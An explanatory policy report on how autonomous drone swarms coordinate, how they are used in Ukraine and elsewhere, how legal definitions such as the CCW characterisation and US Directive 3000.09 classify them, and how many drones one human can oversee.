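# Prohibiting and licensing autonomous drone swarms

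## How drone swarms work and where they are used

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that exchange information and adjust to one another to carry out a common task. Most are small aircraft, though engineers are also developing mixed groups with boats and ground robots. A swarm can range from three vehicles to thousands, according to *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a briefing from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Armed forces want swarms largely because one person could control many drones, which would greatly reduce the number of people needed. Unless it follows a pre-programmed path, even a small drone can take up to six people to control and maintain, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times reprinted from The Economist.

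A state that wants to restrict drone swarms can regulate each use separately, or it can adopt a default prohibition, which bans swarms unless an authority has approved them, and then grant licences with conditions. Either way, the drafters have to know which decisions a person makes and which software makes, and that depends on how the drones coordinate.

### Four ways to coordinate drones

Some groups of drones follow a script. Engineers compute every flight path before launch and load one onto each drone. In the air, the drones follow their paths on a timed schedule and exchange no information. Light shows generally work this way. According to *Drone swarms* (Verbruggen, 2021), the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang flew set patterns and did not interact. A script is easy to check in advance but of little use once conditions change. Strictly speaking, a scripted group is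 not a swarm, however large it is.

A central controller can change the plan in flight. A ground station, or one drone acting in its place, gathers every drone's position, computes a plan and radios orders back. Because one computer has all the data, it can search for the best overall division of work. But radio traffic grows with each added drone, and the whole group depends on one machine and its radio links.

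In a leader-and-follower scheme, one drone is given the route, and the rest hold their position relative to it or to the drone in front. This takes little radio traffic, sometimes none. The Russian V2U attack drone uses a similar scheme. According to The Straits Times, each V2U has wings of a different colour so that the drones' cameras can tell them apart. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next, with the orange drone taking over if the red one misses. The scheme can fail when a drone loses sight of the one in front, because it may move ahead of its place in the line and lead its followers out of position too.

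A swarm under decentralised control has no control station or leader. Every drone runs the same rules on whatever it can sense or receive nearby. Under flocking rules, which programmers modelled on starlings and shoals of fish, a drone keeps a minimum distance from its neighbours, matches their heading and stays near the group. To divide up work, designers can use bidding, in which each drone broadcasts a number for the resources it would need to do a task, and the drone with the lowest number gets the task.

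Take three drones, A, B and C, that have to photograph a bridge, a road junction and a depot. Each computes its flying time to every site, in minutes:

| | Bridge | Junction | Depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The lowest bid wins, the winner drops out, and the others bid again for what is left. A takes the bridge at 2. The lowest remaining bid is C's 5 for the junction, which leaves B with the depot at 8, for a total of 15 minutes. A central computer with the full table would have cut the total to 13 by sending A to the junction, B to the bridge and C to the depot. Bidding adds two minutes to the total, but the group doesn't need a central computer. If C crashes on the way, the other two stop receiving its signal and the junction comes up for bids again. A, which has finished at the bridge and is now the closest, goes there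 without an order from an operator.

When drones lose contact with each other, they can duplicate some tasks and miss others. If jamming cuts the link between drones A and B, each calculates that it should photograph the bridge. Both fly there, C flies to the junction, and no drone photographs the depot.

### Emergent behaviour

A's extra trip to the junction is a very small example of emergent behaviour, which arises from interaction among the members of a group and which no programmer wrote into any of them. With three drones and three sites, there are only six ways to assign one drone to each site, and an engineer can check them all. With 25 drones and 25 sites, there are about 1.5 × 10²⁵ ways, even without allowing for wind, lost drones and dropped messages.

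Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, attributes the difficulty of predicting and controlling a swarm to the way its drones interact. Each drone reacts to neighbours that are reacting to it, so a small local change can have a disproportionate effect on the whole swarm. Problems can arise from the rules the drones follow, an operator's intervention, or surroundings that the designers did not foresee. Even in simulation, the same scenario can end very differently if the starting state changes. Designers can correct the swarm's behaviour only indirectly, by changing the rules or tuning their parameters. Buyers accept this because the same interaction lets a swarm close gaps after losing drones and keep operating.

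Hälterlein concludes that some of the uncertainty cannot be removed. The study draws on US military documents and engineering papers, not on records of failures by swarms in service, and its conclusion probably fits a swarm of several hundred drones better than a group of one scout and two bombers. But small groups that follow strict rules can also fail. In December 2020, researchers on the US military's Golden Horde programme flew two weapons with a playbook of pre-written strategies. Verbruggen reports that the weapons bombed the wrong target.

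### Jamming and decisions on board

Electronic warfare is the main reason designers move decisions onto the drones themselves. A jammer can drown out the radio link between pilot and drone or block satellite navigation, and a drone that needs constant instructions is then lost. Relying on one command post also gives the enemy a single target. The US defence research agency DARPA has therefore started work on teams of machines that divide tasks among themselves without constant direction from one centre, according to *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web.

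Ukraine already routinely uses single drones that can fly themselves to a target chosen by a pilot. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test its reporter watched near Kyiv, in which a pilot chose a moving car, waited for the camera to lock on and let go of the control stick. The on-board computer, which can take over for the last 500 metres, flew the drone to the car. Such guidance raises hit rates from between 10 and 20 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent, according to figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, cited in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026). These drones do not form a swarm, because they exchange no information with each other. If a group of drones has to keep working after the operator's link fails,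 its own software has to share out the targets. Britain's Ministry of Defence gives this as an aim in *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*, its September 2026 call for bids from industry.

Russia may have gone furthest towards full autonomy. In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a CSIS report, Bondar (2026) judges that the V2U drone is likely a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian technicians who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software, but no radio or other parts an operator would need to control them. The missing radio is solid evidence that nobody steers the drone in flight. The claim that it selects targets independently is an inference from its hardware and behaviour in battle, and it comes from one side in the war. Earlier CSIS work, summarised by The Decoder, found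 no system in Ukraine that could find, select and engage targets alone, so Bondar's finding would mark a change if it holds.

### Military use in late 2026

In the best-known demonstration, in 2016, the US Department of Defense released 103 Perdix micro-drones, which it had designed for launch from fighter jets. According to the department, the drones decided collectively when one task was complete and moved to the next, and when a few appeared to crash, the rest rearranged themselves. The next goal was to fly 1,000 drones. A Chinese partnership of academics and companies reportedly flew 67 drones in a similar test the same year. Verbruggen considered both tests steps towards a swarm and argued in early 2021 that no true swarm had reached a battlefield. That May, the Israeli military used a system called Legion-X in Gaza to search for targets and relay information, but it remains unclear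 how its drones communicated.

Ukraine is the first country known to have used drone swarms routinely in combat. To Vima's *AI Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield*, a reprint of Wall Street Journal reporting from September 2025, relies chiefly on a senior officer whose unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. The officer typically flew three drones, other units had flown as many as eight, and the company had tested 25. A common mission sends one reconnaissance drone and two small bombers against a trench. The operator sets a zone to search and gives the command to engage once the drones spot an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps the route, and the software determines which bomber releases its load and when. Three people run a mission that would otherwise take nine. In early versions, the drones exchanged so much data that they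 overloaded the network.

Accounts of the human role do not quite match, and for a regulator they describe different degrees of control. Swarmer told the Journal that a person ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. In an interview with the news agency AFP, carried in blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026), Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said that either pilots attack manually or operators select the targets and the drones carry out the strikes. The officer described an operator picking a zone, with the specific trench identified only afterwards.

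Ukrainian officials make more modest claims than the company. Danylo Tsvok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, told AFP in May 2026 that swarms were in the test phase, and the deputy commander-in-chief said that projects were not yet large-scale. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an analysis published in August by the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi, found that neither side was using swarms at scale. It also identified two common misuses of the word "swarm". Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones are salvoes, since the drones generally follow assigned routes. Operation Spiderweb, in which Ukraine struck Russian air bases with 117 drones in June 2025, succeeded because of eighteen months of human planning.

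A hundred swarm missions are a very small share of the wider drone war. The share would still be very small if dozens of units swarmed as often as the officer in the Journal's report. One branch of Ukraine's forces flew 710,564 missions between September and November, by its commander's count in UNIAN's *Unmanned Systems Forces Set a Record* (2026). Ukraine expects to make 10 million drones in 2026, President Zelenskyy said in NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026).

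Other systems are known mainly from demonstrations and their makers' claims. The American company Auterion says its Nemyx software attacks targets in priority order and reassigns a lost drone's target to another drone. A Pentagon video from January 2026 shows several drones using it to hit targets in quick succession. It is uncertain whether Nemyx has been used for swarming in combat. Ukrainian analysts cited by The Straits Times say mature swarms of tens of drones are still two or three years away, mostly because the radio networks that link the drones are hard to expand.

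The largest open effort in the United States is the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet of air, sea and land vehicles from different makers. The Pentagon opened a contest for it in January 2026 with up to $100 million in awards. A commander would state the desired effect, limits and timing in plain language, and the software would turn that into instructions for the vehicles. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Los Angeles Times, cites people familiar with the bids who said OpenAI's part covers only the translation of spoken commands, not operating the swarm or choosing targets. Later phases of the contest include target acquisition and engagement, according to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*.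 The contest was due to last six months, but ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* shows that it was still running in November and that the department had published no results, so outsiders cannot yet say how many vehicles one person managed.

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters for the armed services' scattered drone programmes. The founding memorandum provides for the command to have its own personnel, budget and authority to buy equipment, according to an early assessment by Ryan (2026). Officials aim for a first operating capability by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026), but a new combatant command needs legislation from Congress.

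China's current capability is harder to judge. Apart from the 67-drone test, Verbruggen mentions naval swarms in development, and Hälterlein lists China among more than a dozen countries with research programmes. This is evidence that China is working on swarms, but we can infer little from it about what Chinese units could field today.

### Civil use and the law that applies

Civilian use of drone swarms is less advanced than military use. The only familiar civilian use is light shows, in which the drones follow a script. The US Government Accountability Office also lists sowing and treating crops, searching for missing people, and fighting wildfires, where drones would map a fire, find access points and drop liquid on it. It describes most of these as potential uses and gives no counts of actual use. Tracking the positions of many drones outside a controlled site was still a significant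 problem in 2023, and smoke and wind make it harder in a real emergency.

Several bodies of law already apply to drone swarms. The law of war requires those who fight, whatever weapon they use, to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against military gain. Arms control deals with the weapons themselves, and states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Verbruggen observes that most arms control treaties address individual weapons, whereas the harm a swarm can do comes from its drones acting together. Export controls limit who may buy the parts, but their results are uneven. Of 705 AI-related components that Bondar identified in Russian drones, more than half came from companies headquartered in the United States. Aviation safety law governs civil flights. At the time of GAO's briefing, US rules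 let one person fly only one drone at a time, so flying a swarm required a waiver.

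## What makes a group of drones an autonomous swarm

The American waiver rule counts drones per pilot, so it works without a definition of a swarm. A ban on autonomous swarms would need separate definitions of "swarm" and "autonomous". Three drones that divide up a forest fire to map it are a swarm, but they carry no weapon. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles until it detects a radar and then dives on it, selects its own target but doesn't need other drones. A law that treats "autonomous swarm" as a single idea can easily forbid the mapping drones and allow the Harpy.

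### Number, coordination and control

UNIDIR's *Robotic Swarms*, a 2020 brief from the UN's disarmament research institute, acknowledges that states, companies and engineers have not agreed on what a swarm is. Its working definition covers several robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a goal collectively, and two can be enough. The robots must exchange information, because otherwise they are only a collection of individuals, but they can do so by watching one another instead of by radio. By this standard, a group of Russia's V2U drones, with their colour-coded wings, can be a swarm, and a rule that applied only to drones linked by radio would not cover it.

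Verbruggen (2019) also uses coordination as the test for a swarm in *The Question of Swarms Control*, and calls several weapons that attack at once without communicating a "proto-swarm". In the paper's account, the operator steers the whole swarm or parts of it rather than controlling each unit separately. The equipment matters less, since a swarm can mix simple and complex machines and can include fixed sensors or even a crewed aircraft.

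GAO defines a swarm as three or more drones that cooperate with limited need for human attention. A US Army office used a similar definition in 2021, when it asked industry for ideas for an attack swarm. It described the swarm as three or more aircraft that cooperate "in a decentralized manner" with "limited or no control" from an operator, according to DroneXL's *Pentagon explores deployment of autonomous offensive drone swarms*. The request has no legal force, but it shows that the office wanted the operator's role to be small.

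The US Munitions List, the register of defence goods that need an export licence, has an entry for drone flight control systems with "swarming capability". In the entry, the State Department explains that the term means the aircraft interact with each other to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to coordinate targeting.

| Definition | Minimum number | Coordination | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
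| UNIDIR | Two | Required | Not part of the definition |
| Verbruggen | None given | Required | Operator steers the group, not each unit |
| GAO | Three | Required | Limited need for it |
| US Army request | Three | Required, and decentralised | Limited or none |
| US Munitions List | None given | Staying together without colliding is enough | Not part of the definition |

The number of drones is a poor test of whether a group is a swarm. If a law applied to groups of ten or more, a unit could launch ten groups of nine. Whether those were ten small swarms or one swarm of ninety would depend on whether the groups exchanged information, so the regulator would still have to assess coordination. A threshold of three would cover the most common swarm mission in Ukraine, which uses three drones, but it would also cover a farmer who might use the same number. Numbers are more useful in a licence,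 where an authority can cap the number of drones as one of the operating limits.

If a swarm were defined by the absence of human control, a manufacturer could avoid the definition by adding an operator's screen, and the authority would have to judge how good the oversight was before it knew whether the rule applied. It makes more sense to decide first whether the group is a swarm and then ask who oversees it.

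Coordination is harder to check than the number of drones, because a scripted show and a swarm can look identical from the ground. An inspector could remove one drone during a trial and see whether the others change what they do. In a swarm, another drone can take over the missing one's task, whereas a scripted show is left with a gap in the picture.

Specialists disagree about whether a group with a central controller counts as a swarm. Verbruggen notes that many robotics researchers say it does not, while people who write about policy usually say it does, and Verbruggen's paper follows the policy usage. UNIDIR's brief is less consistent. It describes the swarm's algorithm as running separately on each robot, then includes centralised control among the ways to run a swarm. The wider definition is safer for a regulator, because a developer could move the program that assigns targets from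 a ground station to one of the drones without changing the strikes. The licence can still treat decentralised swarms more strictly, because their behaviour is harder to predict.

### Flying without a pilot and choosing targets

A drone can fly itself while a person makes every targeting decision. Ukraine's self-guiding drones, for example, fly autonomously, but the pilot selects the target. Weapons that don't fly can also select targets. In Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*, a story from the news agency AFP, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations gives the example of anti-personnel mines, which count as autonomous because the victim's own footstep sets them off.

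The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) therefore leaves flight out of its definition. Its *Autonomous weapons* (2022) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates it, the weapon itself starts a strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile. *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses nearly the same definition, but finds that states still disagree over the term after more than a decade of talks.

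Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a target. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that operators had directed the drone towards the station and that software then chose the object to hit, probably propane tanks. The evidence comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage and found an Nvidia computer and software that appeared to use visual recognition.

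The drone was an autonomous weapon if its target was the tanks, because the software selected them. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software chose only where to hit it. The larger the target people may name, the fewer weapons count as autonomous. The question of what counts as the target comes up on almost every swarm mission, because the operator will often name something large and leave the drones to divide it up.

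The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines three classes of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An example is a homing missile that a crew fires at a chosen ship. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same, but an operator can intervene to stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive counts this last class as a kind of autonomous weapon, so a swarm that can select and engage targets on its own is still autonomous even if an operator can stop it.

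Whether a weapon is classed as autonomous or semi-autonomous determines whether it needs extra review by senior officials, and accounts of Swarmer's software in Ukraine show that the class can depend on what the operator does. If the operator confirms the target trench before the drones attack, the swarm is semi-autonomous, even though software divides up the bombing. If the operator only marks a zone and the drones attack any trench they find there, the same drones running the same software are an autonomous swarm.

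The directive also defines an operator as a person. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses this definition to show that the judgement reserved for the operator must be human. A bomber in a swarm does not become semi-autonomous by striking only the targets a scout drone assigns it, because the scout is not an operator.

None of the three classes is forbidden. Contrary to many news reports, US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the Pentagon's definitions rather than replacing them. France rules out fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French admiral told AFP that the extent of this control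 varies with the system and the situation. Most of the swarms that armies have described could fit this category, since nearly all of them have a commander at some level.

### The wording negotiated in Geneva

The CCW's expert group came closest to a definition that many states share. It adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Paragraph 25 gives a non-binding description of lethal autonomous weapon systems, which the chair called a "working characterization". In November the review conference gave experts two years to develop an instrument and left its legal form open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

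An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, described such a weapon as "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that could identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. The description still applied if a person set the parameters of the target in advance. It also covered weapons that injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone. The draft left open the possibility of excluding some types of system later.

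In the last months of the talks, delegates argued over a few words, and two of the arguments affect swarms directly.

One was about capability. India wanted the text to cover systems "designed to" do these things, which would have made coverage depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose. The group did not accept this. According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the Chair stated for the record shortly before adoption that the test is what a system can do, whatever its purpose or main function. On the Chair's reading, a swarm that has a mode in which the drones select targets themselves has the relevant capability, even if its crew prefers a mode in which an operator approves each strike.

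The other argument was about groups of targets. The text does not cover a system when the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves determined the target, or a "specific group of targets", for it to engage. The Chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that those people had identified. But if people name only a category of targets and the system decides which objects in it to attack, the text covers the system.

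Suppose an officer sees the head of an army column on video and orders a swarm to attack the column. The drones count nineteen vehicles and divide them up by bidding. On the Chair's reading, the officer has determined a specific group, so the swarm is not covered, although no person has looked at most of the vehicles or assigned a drone to any of them. If the officer instead orders the swarm to attack any army vehicles on a ten-kilometre stretch of road, it is covered, even though the drones do much the same work.

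Several delegations saw the danger. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate on 31 August, records that Bangladesh asked for "a group of specific targets" instead, so that a person would have to determine every target in the group. Panama and Colombia supported the same word order, which the ICRC had suggested. It would probably cover the swarm attacking the column, because the officer had not determined the nineteen vehicles. The Chair refused the change because, he said, the word "group" would add nothing if every member counted as an individual target.

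Ireland wanted to cover systems that operate for a long time, because the operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable as time passes. The Chair then proposed adding a reference to the moment of engagement, to account for systems that lie dormant long after people have set their targets. Swarms can have the same problem. After an hour, some vehicles may have left the column and others joined it, so a drone could attack a vehicle the officer never saw.

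The characterisation does not depend on emergent behaviour, so it covers both unpredictable swarms and swarms that behave the same way every time, provided they can select and engage targets. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that, elsewhere in the report, the final version dropped references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and it blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text.

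### When no single drone does the whole job

A group of drones can find, choose and destroy a target that no person picked, even if none of the drones is an autonomous weapon by itself. Suppose a reconnaissance drone recognises a tank. A second drone, which carries the group's planning software, picks that tank from several and assigns it to a bomber, which flies to the coordinates and releases its load. The first two drones are unarmed, and the bomber goes where another machine sent it without identifying or selecting the target itself.

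Some definitions of an autonomous weapon miss a group of drones that splits sensing and attack between its members. A Congressional Research Service primer describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that independently identifies a target and uses an "onboard weapon system" to destroy it. Read literally, this requires the sensors and the weapon to be on the same machine. The primer is a briefing for legislators and has no legal force, but if a drafter copied the word "onboard" into a statute, a manufacturer could avoid the law by putting the camera on one drone and the bomb on another.

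The word "combination" in the CCW text closes this gap. Mexico told the expert group that "functionally integrated" was crucial because the parts of a system do not have to be physically joined. New Zealand stressed that the weapons and components operate together to identify, select and engage. Other delegations found the phrase unclear. By June 2026 the draft read "a combination of one or more weapons and functionally integrated technological components", as Sari quotes it, and on 31 August the Chair proposed the simpler "that operate together", which he said meant the same. Under all three versions, the reconnaissance drone, the planner and the bomber count as one weapon system.

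A definition also has to limit which systems count as part of a combination. The bomber may rely on satellites, a map server and an intelligence database, which all operate together with it in a loose sense. Australia told the group that the text was not supposed to cover systems that only provide information to an autonomous weapon. One workable boundary is the point where a person makes a decision. Scout and bomber are one weapon if the scout's report goes straight to the bomber, but if an officer reads the report and orders the strike, the scout has only supplied information and the bomber has followed a human order.

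This boundary leaves out software that proposes targets for people to approve. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in a story carried by Gulf News, that this omission made the Geneva agenda "very narrow". He pointed to the 2026 war against Iran, in which American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is about one every 86 seconds. The characterisation would not cover a swarm whose operator approved targets at that pace, however little thought went into each approval.

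Definitions also differ on whether a system must perform every targeting task without a person or only one. The CCW text covers systems that identify, select "and" engage targets. According to the United Nations transcript of one session, a delegate worried about systems in which people only identify targets and the machine selects and engages them. If all three tasks must happen without a person, a swarm could fall outside the definition because a human analyst labels vehicles on a screen. The general clause of U.S. Senate bill S.4697 uses "or" instead, so a weapon system that can identify, select or engage targets without further intervention would be autonomous.

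If the definition uses "or", the bomber in the example could count as autonomous on its own, because it carries out the engagement alone. So could an ordinary homing missile, which finishes its attack without help after a crew has chosen the target. A definition this broad suits a rule that only requires registration or testing, but it is too broad for a prohibition unless the drafters add exceptions. The CCW's "and" works better for a prohibition, provided that the text treats the group as the weapon and does not let a minor human contribution exclude the group from the definition.

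A group of drones may also not exist until someone assembles it. If an operator links drones with software like the Pentagon's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, an authority could have approved every model separately without ever examining the group they form. A licence for a swarm would therefore have to specify the combination, including the types of vehicle, the software version and the maximum number of drones. Replacing a camera drone with an armed one would then require a new approval, as would a software update that let the drones assign targets among themselves.

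### China's narrow category

China has proposed a much smaller category. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones and gave the unacceptable kind five characteristics, which it had first put forward in 2018:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can terminate the task once it has begun.
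- The weapon kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expect.

If a weapon has to meet all five criteria, hardly any weapon is unacceptable. Russia's V2U may come closest among known systems, because it apparently has no radio for recalling it. But the V2U has a computer for recognizing targets, which a weapon that attacked regardless of the target would not need. A developer could take any other swarm out of the category by adding a recall signal.

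The fourth characteristic narrows the category most. The law of war already forbids weapons that nobody can direct at a military target, so a treaty built on China's list would mostly repeat an existing ban. A state could sign it and keep developing every swarm described so far. China allows a high degree of autonomy in the acceptable class as long as people keep control and can suspend the weapon at any time. How demanding that condition is depends on what "control" means when one person supervises dozens of drones.

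### Hard cases

No court or authority has ruled on the cases below. This report reached its verdicts by applying the wording of each definition. None of the cases clearly has all five characteristics that China lists.

| Case | Swarm under UNIDIR and Verbruggen? | Swarming under the US Munitions List? | Class under Directive 3000.09 | Covered by the CCW characterisation, on the drafts and the Chair's reading? |
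|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted light show | No | Only if the drones sense and avoid each other | Not a weapon | No |
| Ukraine's June 2025 raid on air bases | No | No | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| Salvo sent to fixed coordinates, no communication | No | No | Semi-autonomous at most | No |
| Salvo in which each munition hunts for targets, no communication | No | No | Autonomous | Yes |
| Piloted scout; followers strike what the pilot marks | Yes | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No |
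| Piloted scout; followers strike whatever fits a target profile | Yes | Yes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Jammed swarm that finishes approved attacks or goes home | Yes, while the drones stay in contact | Yes | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Jammed swarm that looks for new targets | Yes, while the drones stay in contact | Yes | Autonomous | Yes |
| Crop-spraying trio | Yes | Yes | Not a weapon | No |

The light show has hundreds of drones and very few operators, so it would be a swarm if number and limited human control were enough. It isn't one only because its drones don't interact. If the maker improves safety by fitting sensors so that the drones avoid each other and hold their formation, the flight controller seems to meet the Munitions List's wording, even though the drones are still used only for light shows.

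The 2025 raid was large, but it had little else in common with a swarm. President Zelenskyy said at the time that it involved as many operators as drones, which would mean one operator for each drone that Ukraine launched from trucks near the bases. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and that software then flew them along planned routes. On that account, software finished attacks on aircraft that people had already chosen. Even if every drone had lost its signal, the raid would have been a set of separate attacks, because no drone adjusted to another.

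A salvo of Harpies is a more troubling case. Each munition selects its own target, but a law that applied only to swarms would not cover even a hundred of them, because they do not communicate. Such a law would also give manufacturers a reason to remove the radios from munitions that do communicate. Without radios, the munitions could not share out targets, so several might dive on the same radar, and no operator could recall them. A restriction on autonomous swarms therefore needs an accompanying rule for single autonomous weapons, or it will encourage developers to build weapons that are harder to control.

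Whether a group led by a piloted scout is autonomous depends on what the pilot does. A pilot who marks a particular vehicle has selected the target for the followers to attack, but one who leads them into an area where they strike anything that resembles a tank has controlled only the flight. The December draft made this distinction clear by requiring the absence of human intervention "in the execution of these tasks", that is, in identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The June wording quoted by Sari refers only to intervention by "a human operating the system", so a government could argue that anyone steering the scout is such a human and that the group is therefore not covered. The December wording is better for swarms, because one person may well fly one drone while the rest act alone.

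A swarm can also change its status in the air. Suppose an operator approves every strike until a jammer cuts the link. The drones then follow instructions that the developers wrote beforehand. If those instructions allow them to look for new targets, the swarm was able to select targets from the start, and the Chair's capability test covers it even if no jamming occurs, unless people have determined the specific targets of the attack. The 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 required developers to design uncrewed platforms with semi-autonomous weapons so that, if the link was lost, the platforms would not select and engage targets that no operator had chosen.

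Jamming may also cut the links between the drones, which then stop coordinating and, strictly speaking, are no longer a swarm. A licence should not lapse at that moment, when the drones are hardest to control, so the law should classify a swarm by what it can do at launch and apply that class until every drone has landed or hit something.

The crop-spraying trio is a swarm by every definition compared here, if its drones divide up the field themselves and need little attention. It selects rows of plants and releases chemicals on them, but it applies no force to a target. A ban on "autonomous drone swarms" that did not mention weapons would stop the farmer from using it. The Munitions List's wording also appears to cover the trio's flight controller, because the controller can make the drones interact, which is enough whatever they carry. A drafter can exempt farming by limiting the ban to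 armed swarms. But the software that divides up the field could also divide up targets, so the exemption would have to end as soon as someone fitted a weapon to one of the three drones.

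## What human oversight of many drones can consist of

A licence for an armed swarm would probably require a person to oversee it. Military writers often describe that person's role in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a weapon finds, selects and attacks a target. A human in the loop must approve an attack before it happens. A human on the loop watches the weapon and can stop an attack, but the attack goes ahead if they do nothing. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active.

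A swarm can change category in flight if a jammer cuts the operator's link. A swarm that needs approval for every attack then has to stop attacking, but one that a person was only watching carries on with that person out of the loop. The terms also don't specify which decisions the person makes. On Ukraine's three-drone missions, the operator is in the loop for the attack on the trench but out of it for the individual bombs, which software assigns.

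### Four objects of oversight

Suppose an officer sends 100 armed drones against army vehicles on a stretch of road. People could oversee the attack at four levels:

| Object of oversight | What a person decides | When | Decisions for 100 strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each strike | Whether this drone may hit this vehicle | Seconds before impact | 100 |
| Each target group | Whether the drones may attack this column | After someone has seen the column | One per group |
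| Mission plan | Where the drones search, in what order, and when each phase starts | Before launch and between phases | A handful |
| Operating limits | Where, for how long, against what and how often the swarm may strike | Before launch | One set |

Oversight is direct if a person follows the operation as it runs and can approve, change or stop particular actions. Reviewing each strike qualifies if the reviewer has usable information about the situation and enough time to review it. Approving a group of vehicles qualifies only if the software fixes the list at the time of approval and requires new approval before adding any vehicle that joins later.

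A commander who holds back the second phase of a mission plan until the first has finished is directly overseeing where the drones go, but not what they hit. Operating limits are not direct oversight, because they work the same way whether or not anyone is watching, but they may still be a form of control.

Stopping a strike is also harder with a swarm than with a single drone. Suppose the drones share out targets by bidding, and the operator calls one drone off a vehicle that turns out to be an ambulance. If the ambulance stays on the other drones' task lists, they bid for it and one of them attacks. The operator's veto therefore has to remove the target from every drone's list, and a drone that has lost radio contact won't receive the change.

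According to UNIDIR, directly controlling a swarm's individual units is counterproductive and most likely impossible, so people must increasingly deal with the swarm as a whole. They can state a goal, send a plan or choose from a library of pre-programmed behaviours. This is a good argument against steering every drone by hand, but approving a strike is a smaller task than steering. Whether people can approve a strike for every drone depends on how many drones there are and how fast the drones arrive.

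### How many drones one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the term fan-out for the number of vehicles that one person can supervise effectively. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the basic formula:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can operate alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time is how long a person needs to restore acceptable performance. The "plus one" is the vehicle the person is attending to while the others operate alone.

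If 100 drones reach their targets within 60 seconds and a person needs 10 seconds to review each strike, one reviewer can handle six drones. The formula gives the same answer, because each drone needs attention for 10 seconds and can do without it for the other 50, and 50 ÷ 10 + 1 = 6. The unit therefore needs 17 reviewers (100 ÷ 6 = 16.7, rounded up).

Seventeen people is a best case, since it assumes that reviewers never pause and that a new drone comes up for review exactly when someone is free. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent, a reviewer has 42 seconds of each minute for reviews, which is enough for four, so the unit needs 25 people.

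Drones also have to wait. They may queue while the operator deals with another drone, or the operator may simply not have noticed that they need attention. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the formula:

Fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits ten seconds on average, the result is 50 ÷ 20 + 1 = 3.5. A reviewer can then handle three drones, and the unit needs 34 reviewers, twice the original number.

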